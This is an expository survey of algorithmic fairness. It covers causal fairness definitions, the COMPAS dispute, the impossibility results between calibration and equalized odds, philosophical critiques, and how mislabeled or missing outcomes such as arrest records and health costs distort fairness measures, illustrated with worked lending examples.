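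Kilbertus and colleagues offer a second definition for analysts who would rather list what is forbidden than what is allowed. The analyst labels some variables as proxies, such as an applicant's name, and the predictor is free of "proxy discrimination" if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of predictions. Researchers can randomize the names on job applications, but not the applicants' race. If a proxy raises another feature by a known amount, the predictor can subtract that amount. This is the same kind of correction the bank makes when it subtracts A from wealth, but a causal claim about the proxy justifies it.

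Both definitions require a correct causal graph, which analysts usually cannot derive from the data. They often have to assume, for instance, that no unrecorded factor affects both department choice and admission, and Kilbertus notes that such assumptions can be impossible to test. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) treats each notion of fairness as a causal hypothesis that analysts can test statistically once they state their assumptions. Other people can then challenge those assumptions, but two analysts with different graphs may still reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

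In the proof, the two cases match only because influences cancel exactly, and researchers who infer causes from data commonly assume that this does not happen. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that it happens naturally when people design predictors, since a designer may choose an adjustment precisely to cancel an influence. An exact match between two real situations is still unlikely. But an auditor who knows only that a predictor failed equalized odds cannot tell why, even without an exact match, because both profiling and a difference in wealth can cause the failure.

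### Disparities that the predictor adds

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, asked when a predictor adds a disparity that the outcome doesn't have. They define "introduced total variation" as

|average prediction in Q − average prediction in P| − |average outcome in Q − average outcome in P|.

A positive value means that the groups are further apart in the predictions than in the outcome.

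In one of their examples, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. On the final test, 95% of people with high aptitude pass, compared with 5% of people with low aptitude, so men and women pass at the same rate. But the model uses only the result of an earlier test. All high-aptitude men pass that test, compared with 90% of high-aptitude women and 5% of low-aptitude people of either sex. The best yes-or-no predictor selects everyone who passed the earlier test, which is 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, so it introduces a gap of 5 percentage points that does not exist in the outcome.

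Letting the model use each person's sex as a feature can remove the gap. The model can then account for a failed early test being weaker evidence about a woman's aptitude than about a man's. Ashurst and colleagues proved that this always works for the best possible predictor if the training loss is minimized by predicting the average outcome among people with the same features, as squared error is. Some individuals are still worse off. The predicted chance for a woman who passed the early test falls from 90.5% to 90.3%, while the chance for a woman who failed rises from about 10% to 14%.

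The guarantee can fail when a threshold turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 80% of male applicants for a job studied mathematics and 20% studied statistics, with the proportions reversed for women. If 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass a hiring test, the pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. A yes-or-no predictor that maximizes accuracy accepts every mathematician and rejects every statistician, so its selection rates for men and women differ by 60 points.

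When the outcome is yes or no, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds cannot exaggerate the gap between groups, but a predictor can add nothing to the gap and still have unequal error rates. Introduced total variation is also oblivious, so it cannot be used to distinguish the profiling case from the wealth case. The unconstrained bank's yes-or-no decisions add 8 points to the gap in both.

Ashurst and colleagues measure a disparity along particular chains in a causal graph to find out where it comes from. In another example, reviewers score job applicants on a scale where a degree in mathematics or statistics is worth 5 points. Men score one point above that because they have more coding experience, and women score one point below. The model's only input is the degree. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, it gives mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians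 4.4. The model penalizes statisticians because most of them are women, even though the reviewers' scores may be entirely fair and the degree seems an obvious resolving variable. Analysts who use the 2017 definitions therefore have to examine a variable's role in the trained model as well as its role in the world.

Measuring introduced total variation requires only predictions, outcomes and group labels, but tracing it along particular chains generally requires a causal graph and sometimes the exact equations behind the graph. The theorems also apply only to the best possible predictor for the available features, which a real model may not be. A graph can usually show only that an added disparity is possible. Simulations covered two conditions under which theory allows such a disparity, with 1,000 random models for each. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models under one condition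 and 16% under the other.

The measure uses the gap in the outcome as its baseline. A predictor that reproduces a 76-point gap in repayment therefore counts as adding no disparity, whether that gap reflects accurate records, faulty records or an earlier injustice.

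## 2016 to 2021: the conflict with calibration and doubts about equal error rates

Equal error rates became a public issue in May 2016, five months before Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants because it wrongly labeled them high risk more often. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. Researchers soon proved that a predictor usually cannot meet both standards. Adopting equalized odds therefore usually means giving up Northpointe's standard, which many people also regard as fair.

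### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS rates defendants' risk from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire on topics such as earlier arrests, employment and housing, but not race. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They searched public records for a new arrest within two years, an imperfect sign of a new crime. They compared error rates for 7,214 people, counting scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk.

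The positive outcome here is a new arrest, so a positive prediction is bad for the defendant, unlike a positive prediction about a loan. A false positive is a person with a higher-risk label who had no new arrest. The false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
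| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS fails both conditions of equalized odds by a wide margin. Northpointe defended it by citing the last row, where the groups are nearly equal. That row shows the positive predictive value, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal values across groups "predictive parity". Flores and colleagues, in a separate rebuttal of ProPublica, tested calibration within groups, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often, and found that COMPAS approximately passed.

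COMPAS risk scores were calibrated by race but not by gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters applied their two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, so the data include too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36% and changes the predictive values. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Each of these rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

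### Why a predictor cannot meet both standards

Suppose the bank approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. As before, 60 of the 100 applicants in P would repay, and 30 of the 100 in Q.

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Non-repayers approved | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| Share who repay, among people approved | 48 of 56 = 86% | 24 of 38 = 63% |
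| Share who would repay, among people refused | 12 of 44 = 27% | 6 of 62 = 10% |

An approval is much better evidence of repayment in P than in Q. The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds of repayment among people approved = odds of repayment in the group × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The bank's decision multiplies the odds by four in both groups, but the groups start from different odds. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1 in P and from 3:7 to 12:7 in Q.

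Chouldechova writes the same relationship as an equation for the false positive rate (FPR), with p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and TPR for the true positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, their false positive rates and true positive rates generally cannot both be equal. To make approvals in Q as reliable as those in P while still approving 80% of repayers, the bank would have to cut Q's false positive rate from 20% to 5.7%, approving 4 non-repayers instead of 14.

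There is one exception. A bank that never approves a non-repayer has a PPV of 100% in both groups, even if it misses some repayers. But then the people it refuses in P are more likely to be repayers than the people it refuses in Q. To make both an approval and a refusal equally informative across groups, while keeping the error rates equal, the bank needs equal base rates or a perfect predictor. (A predictor that is wrong about everybody also qualifies.)

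Much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable under Northpointe's standard. With ProPublica's base rates, the equation implies that a predictor with equal PPV and equal true positive rates would still have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9. Chouldechova found that raising the cutoff for a high-risk label to 7, as some of ProPublica's critics preferred, still left large gaps in the error rates.

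Scores have a similar problem, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, analyzed. They ask for three things:

- calibration within groups, in the strict sense that among people with a score of 70%, for example, 70% have a positive outcome in each group
- the same average score for people with a positive outcome in both groups
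- the same average score for people with a negative outcome in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied three conditions for a fair risk score: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. Any score that satisfies equalized odds meets the last two conditions, since they compare only averages. They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible.

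The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of non-repayers, the same in both groups. Then

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 for group P,

0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 for group Q.

These are two straight lines that cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. Every non-repayer must therefore have a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be the same, with many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can approximately hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

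The theorem applies to human judgment as well as to software. It also explains why Ana and Ben had the same equalized-odds score although Ana was far more likely to repay. The scores were no longer calibrated after they had been equalized for people with the same outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one standard over another, but they gave a practical reason to want calibration. Without it, users of the scores have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotal evidence of this from American courts, where some judges mentally discount women's COMPAS scores.

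### One threshold and unequal error rates

The impossibility results do not settle which standard to drop. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for dropping equal error rates, because error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group and may reveal little about how the decision maker treats people.

Suppose the bank knows every applicant's true chance of repayment, given the available features, and approves anyone with a chance above 50%.

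| Chance of repayment | Decision | Applicants in P | Applicants in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Approve | 60 | 20 |
| 30% | Refuse | 40 | 30 |
| 10% | Refuse | 0 | 50 |

The base rates are again 60% in P and 30% in Q. The scores are calibrated, the threshold is the same for everyone, and 80% of the people approved in each group repay. The bank approves 80% of repayers in P (48 of 60) but 53% in Q (16 of 30). Its false positive rates are 30% in P and 6% in Q. A larger share of Q's repayers have applications that look risky, so the bank rejects a larger share of them.

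To raise Q's true positive rate to 80%, the bank would have to approve about 27 of the 30 people in Q who have a 30% chance of repaying, while refusing all 40 people in P who have the same chance. Someone from P could reasonably call that discrimination.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a bank applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates also include people far from it. A higher false positive rate for black defendants could mean that a court detains them at a lower level of risk, which would be discrimination, or that a larger share of them are above a threshold that is the same for everyone.

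Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the effects of equalizing false positive rates in Broward County. They predicted which defendants would be newly arrested for a violent crime, as 21% of black and 12% of white defendants were, and assumed that society wants to detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%. The best way to equalize false positive rates is then to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17% and black defendants with a risk of at least 31%. (The paper prints these two thresholds in reverse, but its discussion makes clear that white defendants face the stricter one.) This would jail more low-risk white defendants and release more high-risk black defendants. Since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, the communities of the released black defendants would probably suffer most of the resulting harm.

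This calculation treats a wrongful detention as equally harmful whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a black defendant might do more social damage, which could justify different thresholds. But the size of that damage would then determine the thresholds, which would equalize error rates only by coincidence.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives, in which unequal error rates are a sign of poor information about one group. In Broward County, the predictions ranked black defendants slightly better than white ones. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored above a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. The false positive rate was still much higher for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse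 by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the 0.76 for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5.

This is a strong objection to equalizing false positive rates alone, but a weaker one to equalized odds. A predictor this poor would almost certainly detect black reoffenders less often than white ones at the same false positive rate, and equalized odds also forbids that difference.

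Another of their examples is harder to answer. Suppose the police begin to arrest many more black people for minor drug offenses, and that these people have a low risk of violence and go free before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls, because the number of defendants who don't reoffend has grown while the number wrongly detained has not. The system would look fairer by this measure, even though the policy hurts black residents. With ProPublica's figures, about 1,640 additional arrests of this kind would bring the black false positive rate down to the white one.

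### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Philosophers took up the question a few years later. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness. Much of the discussion had assumed that calibration and equal false positive rates were both valuable, and that the impossibility results therefore forced a tragic choice between them. The choice is not tragic if only one of them matters morally.

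Grading offers a parallel. A teacher who marks every paper with the same care and the same pass mark will sometimes fail a student who deserved to pass. Deserving students run a higher risk of this in a class where many students are close to the pass mark, but the teacher has not treated them worse than anyone else.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) takes the argument further with an example about coins. Each person in two rooms holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as its score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 50%. No predictor could do better, and it is hard to see how this one could be unfair to the people in either room.

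Suppose room A contains 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B contains 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. Ten heads are expected in each room, so the base rates are equal. In room A, the predictor correctly predicts 9 of the 10 heads and wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 tails. In room B, it correctly predicts 6 of the 10 heads and wrongly predicts heads for 4 of the 10 tails. The predictor fails equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity.

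Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this predictor can violate all of them at once except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. His example is more damaging to equalized odds than the impossibility theorems are, because the conflict arises even when base rates are equal. But he allows that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness, which is close to the modest role Hardt and colleagues gave their criterion.

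"People Are Not Coins" (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to the coin example that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, while a prediction about a borrower usually comes from data about other people who resemble the borrower. The four argue that this difference matters morally. A criterion that fairness does not require for coins may still be required for predictions about a person that rely on what others have done.

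Their distinction points to a weakness of calibration. If the bank ignores everything it knows about the applicants in Q except that 30% of them repay, and gives each one a score of 30%, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 50%, the bank refuses all 30 repayers in Q. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a realistic version, in which a lender scores people only by neighborhood and so turns down creditworthy black applicants, much as in redlining. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem, but testing calibration would not.

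Corbett-Davies and Goel would answer that the bank was wrong to discard information and should use all of it and apply one threshold. That is good advice for a bank that wants to be fair, but an outside auditor often cannot see what information a bank ignored or never collected. Hedden's example avoids this problem because everyone can read the labels.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman defended error rates on different grounds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration is the wrong kind of measure because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how people are treated. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it can show whose interests a decision maker protects when uncertain. COMPAS erred toward harshness for black defendants, whose false positive rate was 1.6 times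 their false negative rate, and toward leniency for white defendants, for whom the ratio was 0.5.

Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Her caution is justified, because the ratio also differs between Hedden's two rooms (3 in one and 1 in the other), even though nobody has weighed anyone's interests differently there. Her argument supports equalized odds only indirectly, because two groups can have the same ratio and very different error rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar endorses her broader point that the choice between the measures is a normative one that mathematics cannot settle.

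Chouldechova's analysis shows how unequal false positive rates can affect sentencing. If every high-risk label adds the same amount of time to a sentence, then among defendants who do not reoffend, the average added time is longer for black defendants than for white defendants. The difference is the time added per label multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, a label that added 12 months would produce an average difference of about 2.6 months. A critic who accepts Hedden's argument can still object to this result, but the objection would be to punishing people for predicted crimes, or to the conditions that raise their predicted risk.

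David Gray Grant went further than Hellman in *Equalized Odds is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). He proposed a new version of the criterion rather than defending the 2016 formula as it stood, and he argued that the new version is a requirement of procedural fairness and avoids several objections to the standard one.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen also questions whether a lack of calibration is unfair, using hiring as a comparison. Still, calibration has kept a better reputation among technical researchers than equal error rates. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (2025) calls calibration clearly desirable, says the same is not necessarily true of equal error rates, and describes the randomizing used to equalize error rates as "intuitively disturbing".

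### Attempts to reconcile the criteria

One way around the conflict is to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example in which both hold, and the bank with rates of 80% and 20% can also satisfy both. It scores the people it approves at 86% in P and 63% in Q, and the people it refuses at 27% in P and 10% in Q. These scores match the actual repayment rates, so they are calibrated. Applying a threshold of 50% to both groups produces the bank's decisions, which have equal error rates.

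The theorems still hold. Repayers in P have an average score of 74%, compared with 52% in Q, and approved applicants in Q are still less likely to repay. Error rates also rarely match exactly like this, because the two groups' ROC curves have to meet at the chosen rates. In 2021, Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar developed a more general method, with which a lender could report calibrated scores and still make decisions that satisfy equalized odds. But where the method needs a different threshold for each group, two people with the same probability of repaying may get different decisions, which is what Corbett-Davies and Goel object to.

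Other researchers accept small violations of both standards. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) proved that when base rates clearly differ, a predictor can come close to meeting both only if it is very accurate or nearly always wrong. They trained models to minimize the larger of the two violations. On four data sets, including COMPAS, this often gave a better balance than existing methods.

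Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out which combinations of calibration gap and equalized odds violation are possible. If the features reveal a person's group, allowing a larger calibration gap between the groups has diminishing returns. The first small increase from zero reduces the lowest achievable violation of equalized odds at least as much as any later increase of the same size. If the features do not fully reveal the group, removing the calibration gap may be impossible, which is another argument against deleting the protected attribute. Their measure averages over the whole population, so a serious violation in a small group may barely affect it.

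Another option is to replace one of the criteria. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a condition related to calibration but weaker. Every calibrated predictor satisfies it, and it can hold alongside equalized odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. It is less clear whether Spanning is strong enough to replace calibration, since the usual argument for calibration is that equal scores should mean equal risk.

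In *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), the philosopher Fabian Beigang argues that equalized odds and predictive parity should detect disparities caused by group membership, so analysts should compare people from the two groups who are matched on other relevant characteristics. In the earlier case where repayment depends only on wealth and chance, matching people by wealth gives both groups the same repayment rate. A score based on wealth then satisfies both criteria, although it fails equalized odds in the population as a whole. The method requires a prior decision that wealth is acceptable to match on, and a critic who thinks Q is poorer because of past discrimination may reject that decision.

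## Outcomes that are recorded wrongly

Equalized odds compares applicants who have the same outcome, but a bank can only compare applicants who have the same recorded outcome. Suppose that the groups do not really differ and that 60 of the 100 applicants in each would repay. The bank's records are right about P. In Q, half of the repayers pay in cash at branches that lose track of the payments, so the bank records these 30 people as defaulters. A predictor that learns to match the records produces these results:

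| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded as repayers | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| True positive rate, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Real true positive rate | 100% | 50% |

The false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so the predictor appears to satisfy equalized odds in the bank's records. But it refuses 30 people in Q who would repay. The records would look the same if only 30 people in Q would repay, so nobody can detect the error from the records alone.

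Researchers call this kind of error measurement bias, or label bias when it affects the outcome rather than the features. It undermines the main argument for equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues defended the perfect predictor by arguing that it represents the actual outcome, but this predictor represents only what the bank recorded.

### Two assumptions about the data

In September 2016, a month before equalized odds appeared, *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proposed describing the problem with three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities on which a decision maker would ideally base the decision, the observed space contains the measurements, and the decision space contains the decisions. For example, a college may want to admit people with grit but see only their answers to a survey about grit.

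Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim about fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues use the construct and observed spaces to define the two worldviews that Hertweck and colleagues later took up. Under "what you see is what you get", any two people are about as far apart in the observed space as in the construct space. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so a large gap between them in the data is a measurement error.

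Friedler and colleagues mention a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ, for unjust reasons, but decision makers should treat them as if they did not. The first reading is a claim about measurement. As evidence that measurement can go wrong, they cite research that found that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African-American test takers.

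If the observations are accurate, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar observed qualities similarly, as Dwork and colleagues proposed. If the groups are equal, it can avoid discrimination by giving them similar decisions overall, as demographic parity requires. When the groups really differ but the difference looks larger in the data than it is, parity can disadvantage the better-qualified group, and relying on the data can disadvantage the other.

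Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, added equalized odds to this framework. They say that a predictor amplifies disparity if

gap in selection rates > gap in the real outcome.

This resembles the "introduced total variation" of Ashurst and colleagues, except that the baseline is the real outcome instead of the recorded one. Yeom and Tschantz use this measure to compare criteria in theory, because it usually can't be calculated. They ask whether each criterion prevents amplification and whether it permits a predictor that is right about everybody.

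| | If the groups are really equal | If the records are right and the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prevents amplification, permits perfect prediction | Prevents amplification, forbids perfect prediction |
| Equalized odds | Can allow amplification | Prevents amplification, permits perfect prediction |

With the bank's faulty records, for example, equalized odds allows a 30-point gap in approvals although the real gap is zero.

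People who disagree about the two criteria may therefore agree about fairness and disagree about a fact, namely how accurate the records are. They also need not choose between the extremes. Yeom and Tschantz define a family of intermediate assumptions, in which a share α of the recorded gap is real, and a matching test:

gap in selection rates ≤ α × gap in recorded outcomes.

If half of the bank's recorded 30-point gap is real, its approval rates may differ by up to 15 points. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high can let the predictor amplify the real gap. Yeom and Tschantz leave the choice of α to social research and public dialogue. The test is weaker than equalized odds in one respect, because it compares only selection rates. A predictor could pass while judging everybody in P correctly and everybody in Q wrongly.

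### Arrests in place of crimes

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) defend the idea that perfectly accurate decisions are fair. They write that someone who convicts all criminals and nobody else should not be accused of unfairness. This is persuasive, but no data set lists all criminals. Data on reoffending, including those in the COMPAS dispute, usually list arrests rather than crimes.

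Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. A predictor trained on arrests can learn this difference in policing as if it were a difference in behavior. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) mention a study of drug enforcement in Oakland, California. The study, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, showed that a predictive policing algorithm trained on police records would perpetuate unequal enforcement.

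Unequal policing can also make an accurate predictor look biased. Suppose 50 of 100 people reoffend in each of two neighborhoods, and the police arrest all 50 in the first but only 30 in the second. A predictor labels exactly the reoffenders as high risk. Measured against arrest records, its false positive rate is 0% in the first neighborhood and 29% in the second, where 20 of the 70 people who weren't arrested were labeled high risk. An auditor would conclude that it treats the less heavily policed neighborhood unfairly. Error rates based on arrests can therefore mislead in either direction, and the arrest records do not show by how much.

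### Health costs in place of illness

The best-known evidence comes from American health care. Health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, they use commercial algorithms to choose who gets one. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's future health care costs. The costs were recorded correctly, but they were a poor measure of how ill patients were.

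Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health histories of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This was because unequal access to care meant that less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

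Even equal spending did not mean equal need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that Black patients' costs tended to come from more active interventions, such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both races, so comparing its predictions with recorded costs would not have revealed the problem. Checking calibration would not have revealed it either, because calibration, like equalized odds, depends on the recorded outcome. A score can be calibrated for costs and still understate illness in one group. The researchers found the bias because they also had a measure of the patients' actual health.

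*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. The same paper notes that the findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical center and may not apply elsewhere. The exact percentages probably don't, but the same error is likely wherever an algorithm uses spending to measure need and some patients have worse access to care.

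### Outcomes that nobody observed

Accurate records can still mislead if they leave people out. A bank's repayment records leave out the applicants it refused, and a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if it releases that defendant. Kallus and Zhou studied what happens when a bank's lending rule satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds among the people in its records and the bank then applies that rule to all applicants.

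Suppose loan officers used to approve all repayers in group P. In group Q, they approved the repayers with high scores but only a third of those with medium scores. The bank now wants to satisfy equal opportunity by approving 75% of repayers in each group, and it chooses its new rule from the records of those past decisions.

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers with high / medium scores | 30 / 30 | 15 / 15 |
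| Those who appear in the records | 30 / 30 | 15 / 5 |
| New rule | Approve all high scores and half of medium scores | Approve high scores only |
| True positive rate in the records | 45 of 60 = 75% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 45 of 60 = 75% | 15 of 30 = 50% |

Because the officers were harsh toward Q, Q's recorded repayers look unusually strong, and the bank sets the group's threshold too high. Kallus and Zhou call the cause a "disparate benefit of the doubt". They prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness hurts the same group as the earlier decisions did.

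They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. For every threshold in the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher when they calculated it from past loans than from the full population. In data from the New York police's Stop, Question and Frisk program, they found that adjusting a predictor for fairness perpetuated the injustices the program was already notorious for.

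Reweighting can correct the problem if the bank knows enough about the applicants it refused. The officers approved one in three of Q's medium-score repayers, so the bank can count each of those in the records three times. The reweighted records then show 15 high and 15 medium scores, and the bank sees that it must also approve half of the medium-score applicants in Q. This works only if the officers approved some medium-score applicants and those applicants resemble the ones they refused.

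### When equal opportunity corrects the records

A fairness criterion can be useful even when outcomes are recorded wrongly. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity can lead a bank to the most accurate rule despite biased training data. Under those conditions, a bank that cares only about accuracy has a reason to adopt the criterion.

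Suppose again that 60 people in each group would repay and that the features identify them. The bank wrongly records 36 of Q's repayers as defaulters, this time at random, so no feature predicts whose record is wrong. The table shows how many errors three rules appear to make.

| Rule | Apparent errors in P | Apparent errors in Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all real repayers | 0 | 36 | 36 |
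| Approve P's repayers and nobody in Q | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Approve nobody | 60 | 24 | 84 |

Without a constraint, the bank chooses the second rule and refuses everybody in Q. This violates equal opportunity, because the true positive rate among recorded repayers would be 100% in P and 0% in Q. To refuse everybody in Q, the bank would also have to refuse everybody in P, which looks much worse, so it chooses the first rule, which is the correct one.

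Equalized odds rules out the correct decisions here because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The correct rule approves 36 of the 76 people in Q whom the bank recorded as defaulters, an apparent false positive rate of 47%, compared with 0% in P.

The correct rule approves 60 people from each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, and it makes fewer apparent errors than approving nobody. The example therefore does not support Blum and Stangl's claim that parity also fails in this situation. Parity does fail if repayers are missing from the data. If the records omit 30 of Q's 60 repayers, the correct rule approves 30 of the remaining 70 people in Q (43%) and 60% of P. Equalized odds works in that case because the correct rule still approves all recorded repayers and no recorded defaulters in either group.

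The theorem allows some repayers and non-repayers from group Q to be missing from the data, and some of the remaining repayers to be wrongly recorded as non-repayers. It assumes unlimited data and accurate records for group P. It also assumes that the best possible rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly, which implies that the groups have equal base rates. Finally, it assumes that the flaws in Q's data are random among people with the same outcome.

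Let r be Q's share of all applicants and e the error rate of the best rule. Let a and b be the shares of Q's repayers and non-repayers who remain in the data, and m the share of the remaining repayers whom the bank records as defaulters. Equal opportunity leads to the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2m)a − eb] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)b − e(1 − 2m)a] > 0.

The first condition means that the best rule appears more accurate than refusing everyone, and the second that it appears more accurate than approving everyone. Both always hold if Q makes up at most a third of applicants and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If the groups are the same size, nobody is missing from the data and the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, the guarantee ends once the bank mislabels 75% of Q's repayers. Above that level, the bank would refuse everyone in both groups.

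Equal base rates are plausible in some cases. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes that are similarly common across groups although arrest rates differ greatly. The assumption that errors are random is harder to accept. In the first example, the wrong records belonged to people who paid in cash at certain branches. A predictor that matches those records has an apparent true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity even though the 30 repayers in Q still lose their loans. Arrests also depend on where people live, and health spending depends on access to care, so many real errors probably follow a pattern that a predictor can learn.

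The bank could also use reweighting here. With 36 repayers mislabeled, it could count each of Q's 24 recorded repayers 4.75 times, so that both groups have the same ratio of repayers to defaulters. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for random mislabeling or for missing repayers, but not always for a combination. If the bank mislabels half of a group's repayers and also loses two thirds of its non-repayers, the recorded shares can look right by coincidence, and reweighting then changes nothing.

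### Detecting and correcting wrong outcomes

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which systematic errors in a disadvantaged group's recorded outcomes consistently and substantially worsened predictions for that group, with a weaker effect on the advantaged group. Having fewer members of the disadvantaged group in the data, without such errors, had no clear effect on fairness. Even when the recorded outcomes were only weakly biased, leaving the group out of training altogether could be better for its members than training on those outcomes. The harm was greatest in data sets whose other features strongly revealed group membership, probably because a model can then learn a separate and harsher pattern for the group.

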